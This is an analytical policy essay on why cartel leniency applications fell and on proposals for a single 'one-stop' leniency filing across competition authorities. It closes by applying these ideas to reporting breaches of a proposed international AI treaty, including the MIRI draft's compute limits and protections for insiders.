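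The researchers expected the threat of damages to deter cartels, but it was associated with more of them. As they had predicted, it also reduced leniency applications, since a firm that confessed would still have to compensate its customers. MAN, for example, confessed to the truck cartel but still faces damages awards in Spain. A fund that used fines to pay the confessing firm's share of the compensation partly restored the number of applications and reduced the increase in cartels.

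None of the ten experiments that Hinloopen and colleagues tabulate has more than one authority, and neither does Brisset and Peterlé's. They therefore do not show whether people would find the strategy that Choi and Gerlach predict, in which the firms agree to confess to one authority and stay silent with the other. Two firms could easily agree on this strategy in an open chat, so an experiment that allowed only price messages would probably not reveal it.

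## Why leniency applications fell and what the figures show

Antitrust authorities can count leniency applications, but unlike experimenters running a laboratory market, they don't know how many cartels exist and so can't work out what share of them confess. Applications fell by almost two-thirds between 2015 and 2020, and by 2024 they had recovered less than half of that loss.

### A decade of applications

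The OECD surveys competition authorities every year. The table below shows an index, with 2015 set at 100, made by chaining together the annual changes in the OECD's ten-year review of enforcement. Because the OECD rounds those changes, the later figures may be off by a few points.

| Year | Leniency applications | Cartel investigations | Surprise inspections in cartel cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2015** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
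| **2016** | 83 | 114 | 98 |
| **2017** | 75 | 109 | 111 |
| **2018** | 78 | 95 | 113 |
| **2019** | 67 | 92 | 117 |
| **2020** | 36 | 73 | 42 |
| **2021** | 41 | 66 | 89 |
| **2022** | 50 | 73 | 83 |
| **2023** | 79 | 70 | 72 |
| **2024** | 63 | 84 | 71 |

Applications were highest in 2015, but the series starts that year, so the real peak may have come earlier. After the low of 2020, they rose for three years to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 according to the OECD (2025). They fell by 20% in 2024.

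Leniency applications fell in every region. The first column of figures below comes from Lapenta, and the counts come from the OECD's *Key developments in 2022*, which covers a slightly different set of countries.

| Region | Fall from 2015 to 2021 | Applications in 2021 | Applications in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Europe** | 60% | 86 | 92 |
| **Asia-Pacific** | 65% | 97 | 131 |
| **Americas** | 66% (Latin America and the Caribbean) | 10 | 13 |
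| **Middle East and Africa** | No figure | 8 | 12 |
| **All** | 65% | 201 | 248 |

A few authorities largely determine these totals. Four jurisdictions received 53% of all applications between 2015 and 2020, according to the OECD (2022), and one jurisdiction accounted for most of the increases in Asia-Pacific in 2018 and 2019. In 2022 one jurisdiction received 31 more applications than the year before, while the worldwide total rose by 47.

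The OECD series leaves out applications in the United States. Lapenta reports a similar decline there over the same period but gives no number.

European Commission officials have reported on its leniency applications through ratios and descriptions. Funke's *The leniency comeback* reports that the Commission received twice as many applications in 2022 as in 2021, and three times as many as in 2020. A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024* reports that a senior official said in October 2024 that applications had risen for the fourth year running. The Commission's applications therefore rose in a year when the OECD total fell by a fifth. In January 2026 its cartel director, Maria Jaspers, still called them "healthy", according to Hirst (2026), in *No-poach, information exchange, non-price collusion are on EU cartel radar, Jaspers says*. The law firm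 Jones Day says that Asian companies had also started applying again after several years without any applications.

These statements deserve some caution. A tripling from a very low base may still leave a small number, and the Commission has a reason to advertise a busy programme, since companies are more likely to confess if they think their rivals are.

The pattern is similar at national authorities. German applications peaked in the mid-2010s, and in April 2024 officials in France, Germany and Austria all reported healthy pipelines. A&O Shearman counted 26 leniency cases decided worldwide in 2025, up from 21 in 2024, though many of those cases must have begun years earlier.

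Leniency applications led to only 11% of the enforcement actions in the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026), while complaints led to 32% and authorities began 25% on their own initiative. The origin of another 29% was unknown. The report also covers abuse of a dominant position, for which leniency is normally unavailable, so the share for cartels alone is probably higher.

### What a count can mean

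The OECD counts later applicants as well as first ones. If a cartel has five members and each files with ten authorities, that one cartel produces 50 applications.

Funke argues that the mid-2010s are a poor benchmark. Investigations into car parts led an unusual number of companies to confess, often over several tenders or technologies each. More countries also had leniency programmes by then, so each worldwide cartel required more filings. Once the car parts cases ended, the number of applications would have dropped even if companies were as willing to confess as before. This probably explains part of the fall, but nobody has published a series that excludes those cases.

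Fewer applications could also mean fewer cartels. Borrell and colleagues argue in Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency… Where Do Things Stand?* (2019) that leniency first exposes existing cartels and then discourages new ones. The OECD adds that record fines between 2016 and 2018 may have frightened companies. Lapenta is more sceptical, because studies in the EU and the United States suggest that the share of undetected cartels is high and has stayed fairly stable. Those studies rest on strong assumptions, since they infer the number of hidden cartels from the ones that authorities found.

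Companies may also have become better at hiding collusion. Funke cites Ginsburg and Cheng, who suggest that technology has let some firms replace illegal agreements with tacit coordination, in which they follow each other's prices without an agreement. Those firms would have less to confess, but their customers might pay just as much.

Authorities could tell these explanations apart if they recorded how often their own searches found a cartel. That rate would fall if cartels had become rarer, but stay the same if companies had merely stopped confessing. The OECD figures do not include it. Cartel decisions fell by only about 20% from their peak, much less than applications, which suggests that cartels did not become rarer at the same pace. But decisions often come years after an application, so they may not yet reflect the whole fall.

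### Weaker enforcement and the pandemic

Firms have less reason to confess if they do not expect to be caught, and an authority busy with confessions may neglect its own searches.

The timing fits this explanation only partly. Between 2015 and 2019, applications fell by a third, but investigations fell by only 8% and inspections rose by 17%. If companies were judging their risk of being caught by the number of inspections, they should have applied for leniency more often.

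The pandemic is a better explanation, at least for 2020. Officials could not easily search offices, inspections fell by 64%, and applications fell by 46% in the same year. About half of the total fall in applications from 2015 to 2020 happened that year. But when inspections more than doubled in 2021, applications rose by only 12%. They then rose by 58% in 2023, when both investigations and inspections fell. Companies may respond to enforcement only after a delay. Applications also affect inspections, because an authority that receives fewer confessions has fewer offices to search.

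The OECD doubts that budget cuts caused the drop in enforcement, since budgets generally grew. Authorities may have moved staff to merger reviews, which have legal deadlines, and to studies of digital markets.

Authorities may also have weakened the incentive to apply for leniency by settling cases. About 40% of cartel investigations in OECD countries closed with a settlement between 2017 and 2021, according to Lapenta. A company that expects a discount for settling can wait to see whether the authority finds the cartel. A review of Ecuador's competition policy found that negotiated outcomes had undercut leniency there in this way. But the number of cartel settlements fell over the decade, so settlements are unlikely to explain much of the worldwide decline in applications.

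### Damages after a confession

A company with immunity must still compensate its customers, and confessing makes it easier to sue. It seldom appeals against the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it first, and customers can sue it while the other cartel members are still appealing. The competition lawyers Ritz and Marx (2019) wrote in *Leniency Carrots and Cartel Sticks* that companies often discussed whether to keep quiet and hope that nobody discovered the cartel.

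In the EU, the Damages Directive of 2014 strengthened customers' right to sue, and member states had until December 2016 to adopt it. The OECD looked at leniency applications before and after such changes in the 20 jurisdictions that received the most. In most of the nine European ones, applications fell after the new rules, often more sharply than before. But ten of the other eleven had not introduced private damages claims since 2005, and many of them also saw applications fall from about 2014. The OECD compared trends and did not estimate how much of the European fall came from damages claims.

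Funke adds that European courts rarely awarded cartel damages until about 2021, and that applications recovered just as awards became more common. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company deciding whether to confess has to guess what damages courts will award years later. Kmiecik, Burton and Gordley (2025), in *Cartels 2025*, argue that damages claims had a particular effect in Europe because they were new and nobody could predict how they would develop. On that view, companies might have feared damages most before courts had awarded many.

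Experiments can isolate the effect of damages, though only among volunteers. Bodnar and colleagues (2021), whose work Lapenta describes, let groups of three firms fix prices with and without the threat of damages claims. Leniency applications fell noticeably when customers could sue, but the difference was not statistically significant. Brisset and Peterlé's later experiment also found fewer applications.

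Funke cites a German study which found that a credible threat of damages significantly reduced the number of new cartels. Damages could therefore reduce applications both by discouraging cartel members from coming forward and by leaving fewer cartels to report. Damages probably explain some of the fall in Europe, but they cannot explain a similar fall in countries whose rules had not changed.

### Prison and stricter conditions

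The evidence on how prison terms affect leniency applications is mixed. Australia introduced jail terms for cartel members in 2009 and received fewer applications over the next four years. Lawyers in a British study worried that the criminal offence was discouraging companies from applying. In the United States, applications rose sharply after the 1993 reform, but the rise can't be attributed to prison alone because the reform also made leniency more generous. Lapenta concludes that the question is unsettled. Prison is in any case a poor explanation for a worldwide fall that began around 2015, since many countries still punished cartels mainly with fines.

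Stricter conditions for leniency also don't match the timing of the fall. Ritz and Marx complained that the Commission often gave companies only three weeks to perfect a marker and interpreted the duty to cooperate very broadly. These demands may have deterred some companies, but the Commission's rules dated from 2006. The United States added its duty to report promptly only in 2022, when applications elsewhere were already recovering.

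Lapenta reviews studies of most of these causes, but none of the studies measures how much each cause contributed to the fall. Lapenta concludes that no single cause is large enough to explain it and that the mix differs from country to country.

### Do multiple filings deter confession?

Business groups argue that companies stay silent because they would have to confess in so many places. In its 2014 paper on markers, the OECD found too little evidence to show that authorities were losing applications for this reason.

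Later surveys partly support the business groups. In 2014 the French authority asked companies and lawyers what discouraged applicants. Both groups ranked the burden of the procedure first, but only 10% of the companies and 22% of the lawyers complained about it. In a 2019–2020 survey by the law firm Covington and the Brussels School of Competition, only 17% of practitioners and 13% of regulators called the burden the main reason for the decline in immunity applications. As Lapenta reports them, both surveys also combine the burden of filing in several countries with the burden of satisfying one demanding authority.

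There is better evidence that a confession in one country can lead to investigations and fines elsewhere. After companies applied for leniency in Latin America, the authorities of Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru exchanged information and opened several investigations into the same cartel. The Andean Community, a regional body, then imposed a fine using information that Ecuador had obtained through a leniency application. Leniency applicants can also face penalties outside competition law. The bank UBS received immunity for its part in a cartel in yen interest rate derivatives and avoided a €2.5 billion fine, but the US Department of Justice prosecuted it for wire fraud, and financial regulators in the United States and Britain fined it too.

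These cases prove the risk is real, but they involve companies that confessed anyway, and companies that stay silent leave no record of their reasons.

The number of applications is also a misleading measure, because adding more authorities to apply to can raise it while deterring companies from confessing. Suppose 20 companies each confess to five authorities, for a total of 100 applications. Five more countries then adopt leniency programmes, and half of the companies decide that confessing is no longer worth the trouble. The remaining ten each apply to ten authorities, so the total is still 100 even though half as many companies confess.

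This could explain why applications stayed high into the mid-2010s, even though most programmes began between 2000 and 2010. But it does not explain why they then fell so fast, since the number of programmes grew much more slowly after 2015. Closer cooperation between authorities might explain the fall, because it made confessing in one jurisdiction riskier in others. An OECD and ICN survey found that cooperation on cartels had increased since 2012.

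The recovery also leaves it unclear whether the burden of multiple filings caused the fall in applications. Applications to the Commission tripled between 2020 and 2022 even though companies still had to file separately with other authorities, so multiple filings do not stop every company from confessing. But over the same period, many EU countries were adopting the ECN+ Directive's rules on summary applications, which made filing within the EU easier, so a lighter burden could explain the recovery.

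A better test would compare cartels confined to one country with worldwide ones. If having to file with several authorities deters confessions, they should have fallen much more among members of worldwide cartels. The OECD's totals combine the two groups, so they cannot be used for this test. Later work has made the business groups' claim more plausible, but it has not shown how many confessions authorities lose for this reason.

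### Shielding the first applicant from damages

Many governments have limited what a company with immunity owes its victims. Suppose Firm A and three other pump makers each overcharged their own customers by €30 million. Under ordinary joint liability, all four firms' customers could demand the whole €120 million from Firm A, which would then have to recover €90 million from the others. If Firm A has immunity under the EU's Damages Directive, it owes only the €30 million it overcharged its own customers, unless the other firms cannot pay the rest.

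Since 2004, the United States has let leniency recipients pay actual damages instead of triple damages if they help the claimants. John Taladay argues in the 2019 collection that uncertainty about this benefit has limited its effect, because the law does little before trial and most cases end before then. In 2022, Brazil doubled the damages that cartel members owe but exempted leniency applicants from the increase.

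Britain's CMA wants to go further and free the first applicant from all private damages claims. The Commission objects partly because it often needs several applicants to prove a case. Jaspers argued that a bigger reward for the first could "chill the interest" of the others. In the pump example, if Firm A owes nothing and the other three split its €30 million equally, each owes €40 million instead of €30 million. A company that lost the race would then have more reason to fight the case. The proposal therefore better suits an authority that struggles to discover cartels than one that struggles to prove them.

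Funke thinks EU law would not allow the first applicant full protection if victims could not get complete compensation from the other cartel members. He would instead let the first applicant pay its victims and then reclaim the money from the other members. That would protect the victims, but Firm A would still have to pay first and bear the risk that they could not repay it.

### More investigations and clearer guidance

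Authorities have also tried to make it riskier for cartel members to stay silent. Half of the Commission's current cartel cases began without a leniency application, and it intends to keep roughly that balance, according to Freshfields' *European Commission Says Leniency Returns*. From 2006 to 2017, nearly all its cartel decisions came from cases that began with an immunity applicant. The Commission now screens public data, including what companies tell investors on earnings calls, and runs a tool that lets whistleblowers report anonymously. The United States has added financial rewards for whistleblowers.

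Other authorities have moved in the same direction. According to the OECD, the average number of cartel investigations an authority opened on its own initiative rose from 7.1 in 2021 to 8.4 in 2022, after five years of decline.

The Commission also credits the recovery in applications to eLeniency, its leniency officers and its October 2022 guidance. Freshfields doubts that these made much difference, because experienced lawyers already knew most of what the guidance contained and a faster way to file through eLeniency does not change the decision to confess.

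The dates support Freshfields's view. The online system opened in 2019, a year before applications reached their lowest point. Applications doubled in 2022, but the guidance appeared only late that year. The return of inspections after the pandemic is a more likely cause of that first increase, though clearer guidance may have helped sustain it.

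## Proposals for a single filing, and why they stalled

eLeniency made it quicker to file with the European Commission, but it did nothing about the separate queues elsewhere. Since at least 2012, business lawyers have asked authorities to accept a single filing instead. Their most detailed proposal is the one-stop marker, a single request that would hold first place in the queues of all participating authorities. No group of authorities has adopted it.

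### Three meanings of "one-stop shop"

The phrase "one-stop shop" can refer to three different reforms, which ask very different things of governments.

| Reform | What the company would file once | What each authority would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| **One marker valid everywhere** | A short request for first place | Whether the evidence that follows earns immunity |
| **One full application valid everywhere** | All its evidence | Whether that evidence earns immunity under its own law |
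| **One authority that decides for all** | All its evidence | Nothing |

To accept a single marker, authorities would have to agree on what an applicant must tell them at the start and how to record the time of its application. A single full application would also require them to agree on what evidence to ask for, which is harder. Britain's CMA, for instance, wants to know how far a cartel affected the United Kingdom, which is of little use to officials in Tokyo. The third reform would require governments to let a foreign official waive their fines and, in countries such as the United States, grant companies and their staff immunity from prosecution.

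The EU comes closest to the third reform, since the Commission can take a case away from the national authorities. This works because the member states enforce the same ban and accept the rulings of the same court. The US, Japan and the EU share neither a ban nor a court. Fear of losing sovereignty is therefore a strong objection to a single worldwide decision-maker, but a much weaker one to a single marker.

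### How a one-stop marker would work

John Taladay, a competition lawyer, proposed a one-stop marker in an American Bar Association magazine in 2012. The Business and Industry Advisory Committee, which represents companies at the OECD, submitted the idea to the OECD's December 2014 roundtable. BIAC's *Use of Markers in Leniency Programs* (2014) describes the procedure:

1. The company's lawyer contacts a "clearinghouse" authority, such as the US Department of Justice or the European Commission, and lists the jurisdictions where the company wants a marker.
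2. The clearinghouse checks that the request is complete and sends it to the authorities on the list, with an official date and time.
3. An authority that already has a request from another member of the cartel can reject the new one, but only for its own jurisdiction.
4. The company holds first place with the remaining authorities until the deadline.
5. It perfects the marker separately with each authority, which decides on immunity under its own rules.

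Participation would be voluntary for both authorities and applicants. In BIAC's example, twenty jurisdictions have joined and the applicant picks twelve, perhaps because it does no business on some continents. First place stays open in the other eight, so the company can apply there later, but another cartel member may apply first.

The system would serve only first applicants. If Firm A, the pump maker, held the one-stop marker, Firm B would still have to apply to each authority separately for a reduced fine.

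Because any authority can reject the request, the queues would remain separate. If Firm B had already filed directly in Brazil, Firm A could be first in eleven countries and second in the twelfth. A one-stop marker would make such split results rarer but, unlike a shared queue, would not eliminate them.

Firm A would also have told the Brazilian authority about its part in the cartel before learning that it was too late there. The clearinghouse could avoid this by first asking each authority, without naming Firm A, whether anyone had reported a cartel in pumps. BIAC's procedure has no such step, although American lawyers can already make a similar enquiry in Washington.

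### Hiring local lawyers without a leak

BIAC argued that separate filings make leaks more likely because of how companies hire local lawyers. A law firm can't act against its own clients, so it has to hear the names of all the cartel members before it can take an applicant's case. Small countries have few competition lawyers with an international reputation, and some may already represent another cartel member. The applicant may therefore have to approach several law firms, each of which learns which product the cartel covered and who took part before the applicant has a place in the queue.

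With a one-stop marker, Firm A could secure its place first and look for local lawyers afterwards. BIAC concluded that fewer people would know about the cartel before the authorities inspected, but that is only partly right, because Firm A would still have to perfect the marker under each country's rules. It would need those lawyers within weeks, quite possibly before the authorities were ready to inspect. A leak at that stage could no longer threaten Firm A's place, but it would still give Firm B time to destroy documents.

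### Whom to trust with the alert

The clearinghouse's alert would reach every authority on the list at once, and some may be worse than others at keeping secrets. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of leaking the news. The chance of at least one leak is then about 4% if Firm A tells four authorities and about 11% if it tells twelve.

A company that would have filed in all twelve countries anyway takes no extra risk. BIAC's design lets a company that would have filed in only four leave the other eight off its list, but Firm B may then take first place in those eight.

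BIAC replied that a small group of authorities could start and others could join later. It suggested recruiting from the founding members of the International Competition Network, including the United States, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Korea, South Africa and Zambia. It thought the system could not function without the American and EU authorities and several others.

Four of the five authorities that Firm A contacted on its filing day are on that list. Brazil's is not, so Firm A could have made two filings instead of five.

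Starting with a small group makes the problem of trust manageable but loses some of the benefit. BIAC expected the system to help most in countries with little experience of international cartels, where companies now rarely apply for leniency. A founding group chosen for mutual trust would probably leave out many of those countries.

### Whose form and whose deadline

Participating authorities would need a common list of required information. BIAC proposed the European Commission's list, arguing that it includes everything the United States asks for and nearly everything other authorities do. Applicants in worldwide cartels often file in both the European Union and the United States anyway.

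However, BIAC criticised the same list elsewhere in its submission, calling the Commission's requirements extensive and saying it saw no sign that the shorter American list had harmed enforcement. If the one-stop marker used the longer list, a company would need to know the other participants and the cartel's estimated duration before it could file. Firm B, with only an overheard conversation to report, could still go directly to Washington and file first.

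The authorities could avoid this by reserving a place for any applicant that supplies the information on the American list, then allowing a week or two for the rest. That would probably produce more false alarms, and each would go to a dozen authorities instead of one.

Deadlines are harder to reconcile. BIAC wrote that the applicant would hold its marker "for the prescribed period" but did not say who would set that period. It reported that American markers typically lasted three months at first and that the Commission allowed a few weeks at most. In the same year, the OECD recorded an initial period of about a month for American markers. If each authority kept its own deadline, Firm A would save time on the day it filed but would then have to rush to meet the same separate deadlines as before.

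BIAC's account of an internal investigation shows why a few weeks may not be enough. Employees in countries with criminal penalties are often reluctant to talk, even after lawyers tell them the company expects leniency, so the lawyers have to find incriminating emails first. An outside contractor may need several days to process each employee's files and can handle only a few employees' files at a time. The emails lead to new interviews, which lead to more documents. BIAC warned that companies with too little time make broad claims they cannot support, which can misdirect the authority's investigation.

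The authorities would have to agree on how to balance thorough investigations against the risk of leaks before they could set a common minimum period. Each can now decide this for itself.

### Two requests an hour apart

A one-stop marker would also need a rule for deciding who is first when one firm applies through the clearinghouse and another applies directly to a national authority. Suppose Firm A contacts the clearinghouse in Washington at 09:00, and officials there take two hours to check the form. During those two hours, Firm B emails the Japanese authority directly.

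| Washington time | Tokyo time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 Tuesday | 23:00 Tuesday | Firm A requests a one-stop marker |
| 10:00 Tuesday | 00:00 Wednesday | Firm B emails its report to Tokyo |
| 11:00 Tuesday | 01:00 Wednesday | The clearinghouse's alert reaches Tokyo |

If the official time of Firm A's request counts, Firm A is first in Japan by an hour, but the Japanese authority may already have told Firm B that it was first. If the arrival of the alert counts, Firm B is first, and Firm A no longer has a single filing time that is valid with every authority. BIAC's procedure suggests that the official time would count, but it has no rule for this case.

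Authorities could solve most of the problem by waiting a day before they confirm any applicant's place. The wait would do little harm, since the CMA already takes one or two working days to do so. If Washington and Brussels both served as clearinghouses, they would also need a shared record of requests. Otherwise, they could send out alerts naming different first applicants.

### Control and cost

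BIAC insisted that no jurisdiction would give up any sovereign authority. Each could refuse immunity, decline to prosecute, or pursue a cartel it had discovered in some other way. Authorities that grant markers at their discretion could also refuse the marker, though BIAC hoped they would rarely do so.

That reply is convincing on formal powers, but in practice a participating authority would still lose some influence over how a case begins. When a lawyer calls the CMA, its officials can ask questions and keep the marker as narrow as possible. Under a one-stop system, they would receive a description that a foreign official had already accepted. They could narrow it afterwards, but Firm A's markers would then differ in scope between countries, and Firm B could look for conduct that the narrower ones don't cover.

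However, a single description would remove one cause of accidental gaps, such as the gap that lost DHL first place in Italy. With a one-stop marker, the Italian authority and the Commission would at least have started from the same text.

BIAC argued that the system would be cheap to run, pointing to the Antitrust Division's procedure. An applicant can contact any of the Division's offices, and one senior official in Washington checks for duplicates. Coordinating foreign authorities is more work, because the Division's offices share one employer, one law and one language. The clearinghouse would need staff outside office hours, secure links to every member and perhaps translators. BIAC did not estimate the cost or say who would pay.

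Authorities would probably receive more precautionary requests, because applicants could easily add a country to the list. Firm A, for example, would no longer need to hire a lawyer in South Africa before reserving first place there. Leaving a country would be harder than adding it, because a company that decided not to perfect its marker would have to withdraw formally, and by then the authority would know about the cartel.

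### Are authorities losing confessions?

A single filing is worth this effort only if separate filings stop companies from confessing in some or all of the countries concerned. In 2014, OECD staff found too little evidence on this point.

BIAC's main evidence was an informal poll of 150 experienced cartel lawyers at a conference in April 2013. None had worked on a case with more than ten leniency applications, although more than fifty jurisdictions had cartel laws by then. BIAC inferred that companies were not applying in many of the countries their cartels had affected.

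Companies were probably skipping some countries, but the poll does not show that the cost of filing was the reason. BIAC itself said that companies concentrate on countries with a record of enforcement, partly because they see no credible threat from the others. A company that does not fear an authority gains little from a marker there, however little it costs to file. The poll also suggests that companies usually face ten filings or fewer, well short of one for every country with a cartel law.

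One Brazilian study discusses the one-stop proposal, and another concludes, from cartel cases that Brazil shared with the European Commission, that Brazil does not need it. But shared cases are a poor guide to what Brazil might be missing, because they leave out any cartel that a company reported in Brussels but not in Brasília, unless the Brazilian authority found it some other way.

A trial by a small group of authorities could produce better evidence. They would need to count cartels, because a system that turns one request into twelve markers would inflate a count of applications. The most useful figure would be the number of cartels each authority first heard about through the clearinghouse.

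### A smaller step in the EU

The EU was well suited to a single filing because its authorities already shared a cartel ban and confidentiality rules. Companies called for one after the DHL ruling of 2016, but the ECN+ Directive gave them only summary applications. Under a one-stop marker, Firm A's request to the Commission would also have reserved first place in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Spain, with no separate forms to send and update.

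The Commission had another chance to reconsider the matter when it began to revise Regulation 1/2003. It evaluated the regulation between 2022 and 2024, with the help of a study that drew on more than 250 interviews with lawyers, according to the European Commission. In July 2025 it listed the changes it was considering in the European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025):

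- orders to preserve documents and data
- inspections that reach business records wherever a company stores them
- a power to summon people and question them
- faster interim measures, and deadlines for companies to offer commitments
- simpler access to the Commission's files
- fewer procedural rights for people who complain to it
- closer coordination over stricter national laws on the conduct of single companies, or an end to the current system for such laws.

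None of these options concerns leniency or a single filing. The Commission also promised to simplify and clarify the rules where possible, so it could still add something on leniency, but nothing in the document suggests it planned to.

Respondents to the consultation appear to have had other priorities too. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026), a law firm's summary of the feedback from 73 companies, associations and others, covers requests for information, digital inspections and rights of defence, but not leniency. Some respondents may have raised leniency even though the summary doesn't mention it.

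The Dutch competition authority proposed that national authorities and the Commission form joint investigation teams and take a joint decision. They would then presumably have to agree on which company had confessed first. That could lead to a shared queue, although Noerr does not report that the Dutch authority proposed one.

Centralisation is a sensitive subject in the EU. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, complained that the Commission was considering moving more decisions to Brussels, as Eunews (2026) reported in February. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, replied that the Commission "does not envisage eliminating national competences". Her answer makes a single EU decision-maker unlikely, but it does not rule out a single marker, under which national authorities would still decide their own cases.

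The Commission's proposal was due in the third quarter of 2026, a date that Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* repeated. That quarter has passed, apparently without press reports of a proposal or a delay, so it is unclear whether the Commission has published one, and there is no text to show its position on leniency. Under the timetable MLex reported, the European Parliament would give its opinion from late 2026, and the member states might not agree on the text until 2028. Companies are therefore unlikely to see new rules for several years, even if the proposal deals with leniency.

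### Why the idea stalled

There are few documented reasons why the proposals stalled. OECD staff thought there was too little evidence that confessions were being lost, and one of the Brazilian studies found no need for the system in Brazil. Neither is a finding that a one-stop marker would fail. Ribera's statement was about national enforcement powers in general, so it does not explain why the Commission left a single marker out of its plans.

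The rest of the explanation is inference. The most likely reason is that the authorities whose participation matters most have the least to gain. BIAC considered the United States and the EU indispensable, but companies already apply to those two first. Both would benefit from better-coordinated inspections and from fewer cases in which different companies file first in different jurisdictions, but they might have to run the clearinghouse and share early information about their best cases with authorities they trust less. The countries that would gain the most cannot start the system without the United States and the EU.

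The timing was also poor. BIAC made its submission in December 2014, and applications peaked the following year, according to OECD figures. Authorities receiving plenty of applications had little reason to redesign their queues. By the time applications had clearly fallen, the EU had already chosen summary applications, and authorities elsewhere were relying on waivers to coordinate their cases. Both measures made separate queues more workable, which weakened the case for replacing them.

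EU authorities kept separate queues even though they share a cartel ban and confidentiality rules, so authorities that share neither will probably find a worldwide single marker harder to accept. But the EU also had less need for a single marker, because the Commission can take over the case against a large European cartel and make the national queues irrelevant. No authority can do that for a cartel that operates in the EU, the US and Japan.

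## Who could receive a report that an AI treaty had been broken

To create a single queue for leniency applicants, antitrust authorities would have to merge queues they have run separately for decades. Governments that sign an AI treaty could set up a single queue from the start. As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limiting AI development appears to be in force or under formal negotiation.

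### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, have come closest. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the summit produced no binding agreement on AI.

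The White House named its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating limits on superintelligence.

The incident channel connects governments, so an engineer could not use it to report an employer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each country should be able to warn the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. But nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to keep humans involved in major military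 decisions, again without explaining how, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In a Caixin commentary that month, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the two countries agreed on such duties, companies that breached them could confess to the breach.

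The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap AI development. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called on rival developers on 30 November 2026 to agree on shared limits for superintelligence. A pact among companies would not be a treaty, and no regulator could punish a breach unless a law or contract made the pact binding. Competition authorities might also take an interest in rivals agreeing to limit what they build.

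### Whistleblowers and confessing participants

Proposals for an AI treaty cover whistleblowers in much more detail than leniency applicants, who have different needs because they took part in the breach and mainly fear punishment. A whistleblower may be entirely innocent and mainly fears the employer.

| | Whistleblower | Leniency applicant |
|---|---|---|
| **Part in the breach** | Often none | Took part |
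| **Who reports** | An individual | Usually a company |
| **What the reporter needs** | Protection from retaliation, and perhaps a reward or asylum | Release from punishment |
| **Anonymity** | Possible throughout | Possible only at the start |
| **Effect of an earlier report** | May cost a reward, but not protection | Usually rules out immunity |

An employee who took part in a breach and then reports it is both a whistleblower and a participant. An engineer who knowingly wrote the code for an illegal training run, for example, needs protection from both the company and the prosecutor. US antitrust law has separate programmes for these needs, which offer rewards to whistleblowers and leniency to participants.

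### What the MIRI draft treaty would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, has written a full draft treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that governments are not yet willing to sign the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

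The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. It measures computer clusters against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| **Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations** | Banned |
| **Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations** | Banned |
| **Smaller training runs above 10²² operations** | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve |
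| **Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips** | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |
| **Research on better general-purpose training methods or AI chips** | Monitored or banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need around a week to perform 10²² operations, so the same chips would need about two years to reach the limit. A developer who wanted to get there faster would have to hide a larger cluster, and the people who install, power and program it could all report it.

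### Who could punish a breach, and who could forgive it

An international AI body called the Coalition Technical Body would check compliance. It would answer to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and either country could veto its decisions.

If a country broke the treaty, the Council could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Companies and researchers would face penalties from their own governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that these could include prison.

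The international body could not offer a company immunity, because it would have no penalty to waive. The European Commission can waive its own fine, although it also cannot bind national prosecutors. Under the MIRI draft, each government would have to promise immunity separately. Other countries might object to such a promise, since the draft requires penalties strong enough to deter breaches. To avoid that dispute, the treaty would have to expressly allow leniency.

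### How the draft treats insiders

Article X of the draft protects individuals who, in good faith, provide credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. They can be employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers or public officials. It also protects their families and close associates. Governments would have to forbid retaliation, treat non-disclosure agreements as void where they restrict such reports, and offer asylum.

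An insider could report to the international body or through a national channel. The draft requires the two to be "interoperable" but does not specify whether a report to one would count as a report to the other. This would matter much more to a company seeking immunity than to a whistleblower, because only the company would have to be first.

The draft requires the international body to keep an insider's identity secret, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a hidden cluster that only six people know about. Even if the engineer reported anonymously, as the draft allows, or the body removed the engineer's name, Chinese officials might work out who had reported it.

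A report might also not lead to an inspection. The Executive Council would have to approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The report would still reach the other government, which could investigate with its own intelligence services.

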